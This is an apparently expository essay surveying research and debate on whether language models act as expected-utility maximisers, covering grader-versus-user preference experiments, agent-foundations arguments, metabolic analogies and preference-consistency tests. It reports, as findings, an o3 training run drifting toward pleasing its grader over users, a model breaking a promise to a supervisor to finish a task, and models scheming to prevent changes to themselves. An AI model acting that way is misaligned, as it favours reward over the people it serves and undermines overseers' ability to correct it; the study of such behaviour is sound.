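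Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If each copy then wrote code in the style its documents said the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preferences rather than the users'. The researchers first tried the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

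They then applied the method to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later stages sided more with the grader on average. Results for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and European law, changed little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could not finish its task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

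| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

The log-odds of a choice with probability p are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). Under the logit rule, they equal λ times the difference in expected utility between the two options. The larger difference at the late stage could therefore mean that the grader's approval had more utility for the model, or that the model's choices followed its preferences more reliably. It could also mean that the model absorbed the documents more fully. Højmark and colleagues examined this last explanation and others, and found that none adequately accounted for the rise they had measured in the coding tasks.

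The experiment is good evidence that a belief about the grader affected what the late model did. This matches part of what an expected-utility model describes, which is that an agent's actions change when its beliefs about their results change. The experiment also avoids some of the difficulty of inferring beliefs and goals together from behaviour, because the experimenters changed the beliefs directly.

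But the experiment did not test transitivity, independence, or whether the model weighs outcomes by their probabilities. A model following the simple rule "do what the grader likes" could have produced the same results. A test of probability weighting would have to vary the chance that the grader rewards finishing the task, say from 20% to 50% to 80%, and check whether utilities measured at two levels predict choices at the third. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, because a model may seek reward when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

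The rise may not occur in every system. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning will produce reward-seeking, though one failed replication on a different model does not overturn the o3 result.

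Variety in the training tasks may explain some of the difference between systems. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a toy mathematical model, hypothesises that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

To see why, suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts. A habit that works on only one kind of task has about 1,000 chances to grow stronger if there are ten kinds, but only about ten if there are 1,000 kinds. A strategy that works on every task has 10,000 chances in both cases, so it can overtake the habits even if the model rarely uses it at first. Similarly, in the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however unlikely it is at the start.

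A toy model cannot show how often this happens in real training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This framework could help test the hypothesis.

Both pieces of work concern which traits spread, and maximising expected utility is only one candidate. A habit of checking one's work also helps with many tasks, and a model can have it without any stable ranking of outcomes. If reward-seeking does spread, it gives the model a single aim across its training tasks, which should make its choices there more consistent. It would still be unclear what the model would do when it believes nobody is grading it.

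### Other forms a mind could take

Even strong pressure towards some stable form would support the forecast only if that form is an expected-utility maximiser. Anna Salamon asks whether it is in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, where a VNM-agent is an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function never changes. Language models sometimes act like such agents, for instance by scheming to prevent changes to themselves. They may do this because any sufficiently intelligent mind comes to do so, or because they are imitating what people have written about AI. They may also be turning into something that resembles a VNM-agent only in some situations.

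Salamon suggests that there may be several simple mathematical descriptions of a mind, and that each could reinforce itself for a while. People who believe that rational agents maximise expected utility may practise doing so and get better at it. People or AI systems that took some other description as their model might get better at matching that one instead.

An economy may be an example of a system that becomes more capable without maximising expected utility. Economies have become much better at producing what people will pay for, but an economy has no fixed utility function, because the people in it want different things and their wealth changes. It can also violate the independence axiom. Suppose two people have $100 each, and one of them is worried about floods. If there is no chance of a flood, each controls half the money. If there is some chance, the worried person spends $50 on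 sandbags. When no flood comes, the other person controls two-thirds of the remaining money, so what the economy buys in dry weather depends on whether a flood had been possible.

The example is incomplete, as Salamon admits, because nobody has a mathematical account of how an economy protects itself from thieves, invaders or people who take over its institutions. But nobody has a mathematical account of how a VNM-agent would keep parts of itself from acquiring new goals, either.

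The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the question becomes clearer if we ask how much a mind cares about the future. He thinks any intelligent mind must care about it to some extent, but sees no good argument that this concern will crowd out others, such as a wish to act honestly. He does expect agents that care only about the distant future to outcompete otherwise similar agents with other concerns, in the sense of having more effect on that future. Another participant in the discussion accepted that they might have more effect, but doubted that they would outcompete other agents in the ordinary sense, because such an agent might do best by creating others with different aims. For example, an agent that wants to map one branch of mathematics might get further by creating researchers who enjoy mathematics in general and need little supervision.

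Some of these possibilities lead to different predictions. If language models act like VNM-agents because they were trained on claims that AI systems will, models trained without those claims should do so less. If intelligence itself makes minds more like VNM-agents, removing the claims should make little difference, and the resemblance should grow as models become more capable.

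## Whether a theory of ideal agents owes predictions

Some AI safety researchers doubt that a theory of ideal agents must pass tests of this kind before anyone relies on it. They have argued among themselves about such theories since at least 2018, when the question was whether one could exist.

### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo compared intelligence with momentum and biological fitness. Momentum has an exact definition, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as useful a concept, but nobody can write a short equation for it in terms of an animal's basic traits, because the equation would have to describe the whole animal and its environment. Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to the view that intelligence is more like momentum. People who hold this view expect to find a simple, powerful theory of intelligence, and tend to think contradictory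 preferences are bad even in someone who never loses anything by them.

Ngo doubted this view, partly because human and animal minds are messy and so are neural networks. People cope with many situations that evolution never prepared them for, which may suggest something simple underneath. Ngo replied that an animal can also do well in a new environment, and this does not make fitness simple. The question matters when we extend our everyday picture of people as having beliefs and goals to a far more intelligent agent. That might work except in extreme cases, like using Newton's physics in place of relativity, or it might be as unreliable as cavemen reasoning about outer space from their experience on the ground.

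Abram Demski, who worked on such theories at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought "realism" was the wrong word, because things like tables and chairs are real without having an exact mathematical theory. Demski thought rationality was probably more like fitness, but still worth a theory, just as living things were worth a theory of evolution. Another critic pointed out that fitness does have a precise definition, roughly an organism's expected number of descendants. Ngo answered that one could also define intelligence as expected performance on many tasks, but we would then know only how to measure it, not how it works.

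Ngo then restated the question as whether a concept still makes sense when taken to its extreme. We can say that one organism is fitter than another, but it is hard to say what a perfectly fit organism would be. Would it live forever, or have infinitely many children? If "perfect rationality" is similar, theorems about perfectly rational agents do not describe a limit that real systems approach.

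Another commenter asked how much anyone could build on the theory. Programmers can stack many layers of software on top of logic gates because they can predict almost exactly what the gates will do. Doctors can infer from the theory of evolution that overusing antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria, but this is a single step. Arguing from ideal agents to machine-learning methods, and then to systems nobody has built, takes at least two steps. The commenter doubted that a theory of rationality would be precise enough for this. This is a good objection because it would hold even if the theory were roughly right.

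### Ngo asks for a successful prediction

When Ngo and Yudkowsky took up the dispute again in a written conversation in September 2021, Ngo asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted, and whether its record in economics was important evidence for it. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because natural selection shaped people for life on the savanna, yet they also went to the moon. He thought human abilities extend so far because they follow a simple pattern, in which people weigh each possible future by how much they want it and how likely they think it is.

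When Ngo asked again for predictions, Yudkowsky said that new ones were rare, because people had usually already noticed the same things for shallower reasons. He compared this with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Without evolution there would be no reason to expect this, though a sceptic may call it common sense, because organisms might have enjoyed rolling down hills instead. Similarly, he counted it as a prediction of expected utility theory that people want some things more than others and do what they think will get them those things.

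He also predicted that if developers train an AI system until it solves many new kinds of problem, it will tend to put weights on outcomes and on the possible ways events could go. He expected the system to then roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources between competing plans.

Yudkowsky's case is strongest as an argument about evidence. An observation supports a theory to the extent that it would be less likely if the theory were false, regardless of when it was made. Mercury's orbit was good evidence for general relativity even though astronomers had known about it for decades. Yudkowsky added that we have only two major examples of general problem-solving processes, natural selection and human beings. Anyone who refuses to draw a theory from them will end up forecasting AI with some other, unstated theory.

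Ngo could accept this account of evidence and still ask how we know that the observations follow from the theory. People who already know the answer find it easy to derive, and they often overestimate how well an elegant theory fits. Mercury's orbit was impressive evidence because Einstein's equations gave the right number with nothing to adjust, whereas a theory has much more room to be adjusted to fit "people want things". Advance predictions protect against this mistake, as do bets, and Ngo found the lack of such predictions more worrying because there were only two examples.

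Yudkowsky's examples also don't distinguish expected utility from its closest rivals. In prospect theory, too, people want and expect some things more than others, and multiply a value by a weight. The examples therefore support a loose family of theories, but not the independence axiom. Yudkowsky said his forecasts of disaster assumed nothing more exotic than the obvious claims. If so, people's answers to Allais's questions do little to weaken those forecasts, and the representation theorems do little to support them.

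### Is it like probability?

Yudkowsky asked whether numbers, addition and probability were deep theories in Ngo's sense. Ngo said they were and that all three had led to successful new predictions. For probability he cited most applications of the central limit theorem, which says roughly that the sum of many independent random quantities follows a bell curve. We can use it to predict, for example, that 100 tosses of a fair coin will give between 40 and 60 heads about 96% of the time.

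Yudkowsky replied that by that standard, expected utility should get credit for every algorithm that uses it. One such algorithm is optimal stopping, which someone viewing flats one at a time can use to decide when to take one. He thought this was an easy kind of success that had little to do with whether such algorithms would appear inside advanced AI systems. Ngo called these successes better than nothing, but fairly unsatisfying.

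The coin prediction depends on the coin being fair and the tosses independent. If 80 heads came up, we would reject one of those assumptions and keep the theorem. This is Einstein's distinction between mathematics and claims about real things. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a later comment. He thought Ngo was wrongly treating probability theory as the same kind of thing as Newton's theory of gravity, and that Ngo should instead ask how we know that some real thing is close to the abstraction. Ngo said he first needed to know whether the abstraction was definite enough for anything to be close to it. Fluid dynamics, for example, is not a theory of the economy, even though we say that money "flows" and that economies can be "turbulent".

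Yudkowsky conceded that he was less certain about AI than he would be about thermodynamics. He would call a proposed perpetual motion machine impossible and end the discussion, but about AI he would say only how things looked to him and watch for surprises. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest, who should guess which way is north and follow that guess, though with less confidence than someone with a map. Ngo replied that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so the weaknesses of the theory implying they were lost mattered.

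Such reasoning can also go wrong by overlooking other developments. In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that AI systems could become far more capable by improving themselves. Deep learning then produced rapid progress by simpler means, such as much more computing power. Yudkowsky said he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. Ngo answered that a forecast also assumes that nothing else will make its central idea less relevant, so the argument was incorrect if it left that assumption out. Similarly, advanced AI systems could fit the expected-utility model well while something outside it determined what happened.

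### A prediction about bacteria

John Wentworth, who also works on theories of agents, tried to supply the kind of prediction Ngo wanted. Bacteria can often convert one substance into another and back, which is useful when they have too much of either. If converting back and forth uses up energy, they should not run both reactions at once. Wentworth generalised this to the whole cell. At any given time, we should be able to assign each substance a value such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. He had seen no experiments testing this.

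A pair of reactions found in many cells shows what would violate the rule. Cells carry energy in a molecule called ATP, which releases it on splitting into ADP and phosphate. One enzyme uses ATP to turn a sugar, F, into another form, G, and a second enzyme turns G back into F:

F + ATP → G + ADP

G → F + phosphate

Let v stand for value. If the cell runs both reactions, neither can lose value, so

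v(G) + v(ADP) ≥ v(F) + v(ATP)

v(F) + v(phosphate) ≥ v(G).

Adding these and cancelling leaves v(ADP) + v(phosphate) ≥ v(ATP). But the cell also uses up food to make ATP from ADP and phosphate. If food is worth something, the same rule implies that ATP is worth more than ADP and phosphate together, so no set of values fits all three reactions. Biochemists call a loop like this a futile cycle.

Seven years before Wentworth's comment, the biologist Liebermeister (2014) published a formal version of this idea in *How enzyme economy shapes metabolic fluxes*. Making enzymes burdens the cell, and the paper assumes that each active enzyme must bring a benefit that balances this burden. Reactions must then generally lead from lower to higher "economic potential", Liebermeister's term for a substance's value. Consistent potentials exist if and only if the cell's reactions contain no futile mode, a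 set of active reactions that could keep running in the same directions without any overall benefit. This resembles Afriat's theorem, with futile modes in place of circles of purchases. *Enzyme economy and metabolic control* (2014) derives the condition from models in which cells use their enzymes optimally.

The rule is stricter than the one in ordinary chemistry. Every reaction runs from higher to lower chemical potential, so consistent chemical potentials always exist. The sugar loop satisfies the chemical rule because ATP drives it, and violates only the economic one.

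Wentworth expected some exceptions. He predicted that if a cell broke the rule, biologists would find it was getting something useful for the energy, such as a faster response to change. One commenter objected that this seemed to protect the theory when its prediction failed. Wentworth replied that this second prediction could fail too, and that an anomaly with no hidden function would be "a very big strike" against expected utility theory. Another participant compared this with thermodynamics. If an engine seems too efficient, we look for a hidden source of energy before we give up the theory.

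The fallback is reasonable, but there is no set point at which to abandon it. Astronomers proposed unseen planets to explain irregularities in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury, and only the first proposal was right, leading to the discovery of Neptune. A biologist can always suppose that a cycle has a function nobody has thought of. Liebermeister's version makes the difficulty explicit, because which cycles count as futile depends on what the modeller assumes is good for the cell. If we add a benefit for responding quickly, a cycle that counted as futile may count as useful.

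### What bacteria do

Researchers have studied futile cycles for other reasons, and some of their results bear on Wentworth's prediction. Those on the sugar loop support it. According to *Escherichia coli metabolism under short-term repetitive substrate dynamics*, cells usually regulate this loop tightly, so it wastes little energy whether they are breaking sugar down or building it up. *Controlled burn*, a review of how bacteria burn off energy, describes part of the mechanism. ATP inhibits one version of the enzyme that makes G, and a build-up of F counteracts the inhibition.

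Other loops fit less well. The paper on *Escherichia coli* also describes one that earlier researchers found using up the bacterium's ATP when glucose is very scarce. The loop's share of all the ATP produced rose as growth slowed, reaching 8.2% at a growth rate that would double the population about every three days, although one would expect cells to conserve energy most when food is short.

Wentworth's fallback implies that this loop does something useful. *Controlled burn* reports that biologists increasingly recognise roles for futile cycles in signalling, one of the areas where Wentworth expected exceptions. This makes the fallback more plausible in general, but does not show what *E. coli* gains from this particular loop. A direct test would disable the loop and grow the altered bacteria alongside normal ones under several conditions chosen beforehand. If the loop is useful, the altered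 bacteria should do worse in at least one of them.

Such tests are needed because Wentworth's rule can hold in a particular case without its explanation being right. An experiment on another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, gives an example. Biologists had long supposed that cells inhibit an enzyme called pyruvate kinase while making sugar because the enzyme would otherwise complete a futile cycle. *Allosteric regulation of pyruvate kinase enables efficient and robust gluconeogenesis* reports a test of this idea on mutants that regulate the enzyme badly and have several defects. The researchers broke the cycle by deleting a gene for a different enzyme, but none of the defects went away. So normal cells inhibit the reaction, as the rule requires, but avoiding waste does not seem to be the reason.

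Even complete success would not test how organisms handle probability. To test that, Wentworth sketched a second prediction, about stored resources such as fat. Suppose a unit of fat is worth 10 to an animal in a famine and 1 in times of plenty. If the animal stores fat as though it were worth 3.7, it is giving famine a weight of 0.3, since 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. It should then give famine the same weight when it stores anything else.

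### Research without experiments

Ngo had asked for evidence from a theory that Yudkowsky already relied on. Researchers who are still looking for a theory can give a different answer. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes a field that tries to work out what agents are. Altair thinks it falls between mathematics and science, because it studies something in the real world with almost entirely mathematical methods. Altair reads mathematics books and tries to prove theorems, and has never felt that the next step should be an experiment.

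One reason is that the agents of most interest did not exist, and Altair thought they would be too dangerous to build for an experiment. Altair also thought that existing AI models did not show the relevant behaviour. Another reason is that chemists had to discover the laws of matter, while AI researchers already know the mathematics of computation and how their learning algorithms work. In Altair's view, they do not understand what follows from that knowledge.

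Altair's model for this is the theory of computation. Mathematicians worked out much of what computers can and cannot do before anyone had built a general-purpose one, and they have since done the same for quantum computers. But they needed some experience to suggest the right concepts. Altair doubts that Archimedes could have found the theory, but thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have, without knowing about transistors.

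One critic replied that only experiments can show whether a formalism applies to anything. We hear about the pure mathematics that turned out to be useful, but far more of it never did, and computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. The critic added that researchers can already study people, who are sometimes agent-like, and AI models, which are easy to question, and asked why anyone should expect a theory that predicts nothing about either to be right about the first really powerful systems.

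Another commenter answered with a list of ideas that came from thought rather than experiment, including Einstein's work on simultaneity and Turing's machines. The commenter also pointed out that most experiments lead nowhere, so counting failures is a poor way to judge a method whose successes have been so valuable. The critic replied that those ideas succeeded because scientists later tested and refined them. The two positions are closer than they sound, because thought can produce a good theory even if we may still need observations to know that it is good.

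Altair accepted most of this. The essay's remarks about experiments did not rule out all contact with reality, and Altair often worries about whether an assumption matches the world. But after more than three years of work, Altair had no theory to test ("I don't even have one yet"), and finding one might take a few more years. It would be meant to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This is a fair answer to the demand for experiments now, but it also means that nobody can yet use the theory as evidence about how AI systems will behave.

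The comparison with computation has weaknesses. Commenters doubted Altair's claim that Turing developed the theory in order to build better computers, since his 1936 paper addressed a problem in pure logic, and Altair was not very confident about the history. A more serious weakness is that engineers design computers to carry out the operations in the theory, whereas nobody designs learned systems to match a theory of agents, so we have to find out whether they do.

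Someone else compared the field to string theory, whose critics complain that its subject matter is beyond the reach of experiments. Altair denied that most of the work was about idealised superintelligent systems. One participant offered a prediction that apparently came true, that language models would be reasonably good at continuing sequences produced by randomly chosen computer programs without extra training. Shorter programs were more likely to be chosen. The participant called the link to theory very loose, and the result concerns how models learn patterns, so it doesn't directly support a claim about how they choose.

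### Ngo changes his mind

In the discussion of *Agent foundations*, Ngo wrote that his position had changed dramatically and was now very close to the "realism" he had criticised in 2018. He thought researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. But he still did not think expected utility was the right theory. After leaving OpenAI, he began working on a theory in which an agent consists of smaller agents that compete and cooperate.

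One of his examples shows why. Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and their utilities rise in proportion to their shares. They want to merge into a single agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities. If Alice gets a share c of the cake, this average is a × c + b × (1 − c), where a and b are the weights. If a is larger, the merged agent gives Alice everything, and if b is larger, it gives everything to Bob. If they are equal, it is indifferent to how the cake is divided, so the smallest bribe could decide the division. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cake, but an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. Ngo thinks they would do better to agree on a procedure, such as letting one cut and the other choose, and follows the researcher Scott Garrabrant in giving up the independence axiom.

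Ngo's main conjecture is that two routes lead to the same theory. One starts with expected-utility maximisers that bargain over how to make joint decisions, and the other with an account from neuroscience in which goals are a kind of fixed belief. A proof of this would be a mathematical result, and Ngo would still need observations of people or AI systems to show that any of them are built this way.

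## What tests on language models have found

Researchers can test language models more thoroughly than people, because a model can answer thousands of questions cheaply and doesn't get bored. In 2023, Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to divide budgets involving risk, time, sharing with others, and food. Andrews reports that its average score on the efficiency index was above 0.997, better than people's in similar experiments. But the test used few budgets, each covering only two goods, so GPT-3.5 had few chances to make inconsistent choices. Later, harder tests have produced more mixed results.

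### The four axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote questions for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The model could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

To test completeness, researchers asked the model each question, such as whether it preferred $100 today or $105 tomorrow, twice with the options swapped. They counted it as a violation if the model refused to compare the options or if its answer changed with their order. To test transitivity, they asked about all three pairs from sets of three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent while someone dies. To test continuity, they had the model choose between $20 for certain and a gamble on $30 or $10, while raising the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. The model passed if it switched to the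 gamble once and didn't switch back. To test independence, they had it choose between two options and then between mixtures of each with the same third option.

Models that reasoned in writing before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately. This held across several model families and sizes.

The continuity and independence results are weaker evidence than they look. The questions included an instruction to maximise money, so they test whether a model can pursue a stated goal rather than whether it has stable preferences of its own. The tests are also easy to pass. An agent that refused the gamble until $30 was certain would violate continuity but still pass, because it would switch only once. In the example given for independence, both options pay $10 with a 33% chance, and otherwise one pays $30 and the other $20. Anyone who prefers more money will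 choose the option that can pay $30, including people who choose A and D in Allais's questions.

In other questions, which stated no goal, the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B chose between a certain sum and a gamble whose average payout was up to 15% higher or lower. Its choices switched sharply where the average payout equalled the certain sum, and it treated probabilities almost exactly as stated. This is better evidence for the expected-utility formula, with utility proportional to money. But a model that had learned to multiply a prize by its chance and pick the larger number would behave the same way.

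The same model did less well on questions that arithmetic could not settle. When asked to price objects, it named lower prices for selling than for buying, the opposite of what people usually do. Anyone who will sell a mug for $8 and buy it back for $10 is open to a simple money pump, losing $2 each time the trades are repeated.

Qwen3's written reasoning also makes its answers harder to interpret. In one case, given a choice between $20 and $30, it wrote that it could not receive money and considered whether the question was a test. It concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

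### Two conditions called independence

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested twelve models, which answered with a single letter and no reasoning. They chose between investments with different expected returns and standard deviations (how much the return varies), such as 5% and 10% for one and 12% and 20% for the other. When one investment had both a higher expected return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. Eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1.000 for transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. The measure covers only cases in which two choices imply what the third should be, so choosing at random would score 0.5, not the 0.75 expected if every set of three choices counted.

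The models did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option to a menu should not change your preference between the options already on it. If you prefer tea to coffee, you should not switch to coffee because the café also sells stale tea. The independence axiom has a similar name but is about mixing the same lottery into two options. Someone who violates that axiom in Allais's questions may still satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The starlings whose choices changed when a decoy appeared violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives in a test that did not involve mixing lotteries.

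The researchers tested a strict form of the condition. They added a third investment, worse than the original two, and checked whether the odds of choosing one of those two over the other stayed the same. If the odds change by a factor of r, the score is 2 ÷ (1 + r), so unchanged odds score 1. Average scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. In a single comparison, these scores would mean that the odds changed by factors of about 1.2 and 15.

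A 15-fold change in the odds may hardly affect what a model chooses. If the odds fall from 15,000 to 1 to 1,000 to 1, the model will still almost always choose the same option, so the instability matters mainly when two options are nearly tied. Under the logit rule, the same shift in utility also changes the odds more for a model that chooses more decisively. Gemma's estimated decisiveness was about forty times Llama's, so its low score does not show that the extra option affected its utilities more than Llama's.

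All twelve models in the investment study were risk-averse, although Qwen3-4B was close to risk-neutral in the other study. This may be because Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, or because that study's questions stated prizes and probabilities, which it could multiply. The investment questions gave no probabilities, so the results show a fairly stable trade-off between return and risk, but not whether a model weighs outcomes by how likely they are.

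Changing the form of the question can also reverse a preference between gambles. The post *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes 25,920 queries to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In its example, a business has one sales lead with an 80% chance of a $300 job and another with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. A model recommends calling the first lead, but in a separate session it puts a higher selling price on the second.

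If the model is indifferent between each lead and its price, and prefers more money to less, the prices imply that the second lead is better. No single utility function fits both answers. Psychologists found the same reversal in people in the early 1970s, so the models may have learned it from human writing.

Some changes in wording give a model a good reason to choose differently. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose a premium product far more often when the purchase was a special treat than when it was a normal one. A buyer who wants a treat probably wants the better product, so this is not clearly an inconsistency. Models also chose the premium product 36% more often when the buyer was paying with a gift card rather than from a bank account, which is harder to justify.

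### Rankings of moral wrongs

An earlier study, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025), tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 for transitivity, and they generally passed. The only violations came from versions further trained for conversation.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results when they asked about moral principles in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They gave five models pairs of short stories and asked which described the worse act. Each story violated one of seven principles, such as not hurting people physically, fairness or loyalty. The researchers used six sets of stories, which differed in how serious the violations were, and presented each set in two orders, giving 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all. They could read the probability of each answer directly, so they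 did not have to estimate it.

They compared these probabilities with two accounts of why choices vary. In the first, the model has one ranking but sometimes departs from it, so at least half the time it should choose the option it ranks as better. In 36 of the 60 sets, some ranking met this condition. Only eight sets met a stricter version that required at least 90%, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets fitted the second account, in which the model draws one of several rankings each time it answers.

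The account that allows several rankings fitted fewer sets than the account that allows only one because it restricts the choice probabilities more tightly. It also restricted them more tightly when Regenwetter and colleagues applied it to Tversky's gambles.

Thirty-six sets is far more than chance would produce. If coin flips decided every pairwise comparison of seven principles, the choices would fit a single ranking about once in 400 attempts. But reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and second from last in the other. A model that tends to favour whichever story comes first can produce a consistent ranking in each order, with one ranking nearly the reverse of the other.

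Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets. Four of the five models now fitted both accounts, and all four ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last. For three of these four, the averaged ranking matched none of its rankings from the individual sets. The invented figures below show how averaging can create an order that was not there before.

| | Chooses x over y | Chooses y over z | Chooses x over z | Ranking |
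|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 40% | None, because the choices form a circle |
| Reversed order | 30% | 30% | 80% | None, because the choices form a circle |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% | x, y, z |

This may explain part of the conflict with Chawla and colleagues, who found that a mixture of rankings often predicted models' answers better than a single ranking did. They combined answers from both orders and several wordings, and tested which account predicted best. Wasson and colleagues tested whether each set satisfied every restriction separately. A mixture can predict answers better than a single ranking and still fail this stricter test.

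The investment study found much less trouble with order, probably because its options usually differed clearly in return or risk. None of the five models in the moral study reasoned before answering, so the study does not show whether reasoning would make the rankings more stable.

### Utilities for 500 outcomes

The best-known evidence that language models have utility functions comes from Mazeika and colleagues. Their questions covered 500 outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They gave each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, and fitted these numbers to the answers using

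P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Larger models' answers fitted better. For the largest models, the chance that three outcomes formed a circle was below 1%, compared with 25% for a coin-flipper.

This result is impressive, but it depends partly on which outcomes the researchers compared. Circular preferences among three outcomes are rare when the outcomes are far apart in utility, because the model seldom makes a mistake about any of the three pairs. Almost any ranking will therefore look consistent if the list of outcomes is varied and has few near-ties.

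Mazeika and colleagues also tested the expected-utility formula. They fitted utilities to lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The difference shrank as models became more capable, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of each possible candidate winning, weighted by their chances.

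This is a real test, because the distances between utilities came from how consistently the model chose, not from its choices between gambles. The model could have ranked everything consistently and still failed. But a small average error does not rule out the closest rivals to expected utility. If the prizes have utilities of 0 and 1, and an agent gives an even chance a weight of 0.42 instead of 0.5, the error for that lottery is only 0.08, yet the agent may well violate the independence axiom.

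They also found that GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a sum falls quickly at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. An agent that discounts this way can abandon a plan merely because time has passed. For example, suppose $M in n months is worth M ÷ (1 + 0.2n) to an agent. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,100 in a month, because the later sum is worth only about $917 to it. But it prefers $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, and a year later it will want to reverse that choice.

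The most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues inferred this figure by fitting a curve, a × ln(N) + b, to the utility of saving N lives in each country, then calculating how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. They did not ask the model to make the trade. If a is the same for both countries, a ratio of ten to one requires a gap of only 2.3 × a between their values of b. A model that hardly responds to the number of lives has a small a, so even a slight preference between countries produces a large exchange rate.

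*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises surveys of this kind more generally. It examines whether a model's apparent cultural values persist when the test's design changes, and whether its agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. It concludes that researchers need to check systematically whether their results depend on the test's design. The warning applies to the exchange rates, because a question that allows only "A" or "B" has no option for valuing two lives equally.

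*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested coherence by making small changes to the outcomes in questions like those of Mazeika and colleagues, and concluded that earlier work may have overstated how coherent models are. It describes cycles in which a model prefers an improved version of A to A, A to B, and B to the improved version of A. Because we know in advance that a model should prefer the improved version to A, this is a stricter test of whether a utility function fits its choices than comparing unrelated outcomes. Models given time to reason were less incoherent, which agrees with the results on the four axioms.

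### From answers to effort

A model may rank outcomes consistently when asked and still do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether this happens in seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

They first asked each model to choose between outcomes of four kinds: saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. They fitted utilities by the same method as Mazeika and colleagues and used them to predict choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average and 88.9% in the worst case.

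The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. Each prompt presented the task as a competition and promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Each model did each task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better, without seeing the promised outcomes. They saw each of the 8,400 pairs in both orders to balance any effect of position.

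If the utilities worked as incentives, the models should have written better for the outcomes they ranked higher. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning an outcome by d and lowers the model's utility by c. An expected-utility maximiser makes the effort if d times the utility of the outcome exceeds c, so it should make it more often for outcomes it ranks higher.

The judges preferred the piece written for the higher-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The effect was not clear for any model on any task. By contrast, other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

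| Difference between the two prompts | Which piece the percentage refers to | How often judges preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| With or without an appeal to work hard | With the appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | Harmful cause | 40.5% |

These comparisons rule out some simple explanations. The judges could detect better writing, and the models could produce it when told to try harder. The gap in utility was not too small either, since larger gaps had no more effect. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not improve the writing compared with a contest with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason first made no difference on the essay task, the only one on which Zhou and Ackerman tried it.

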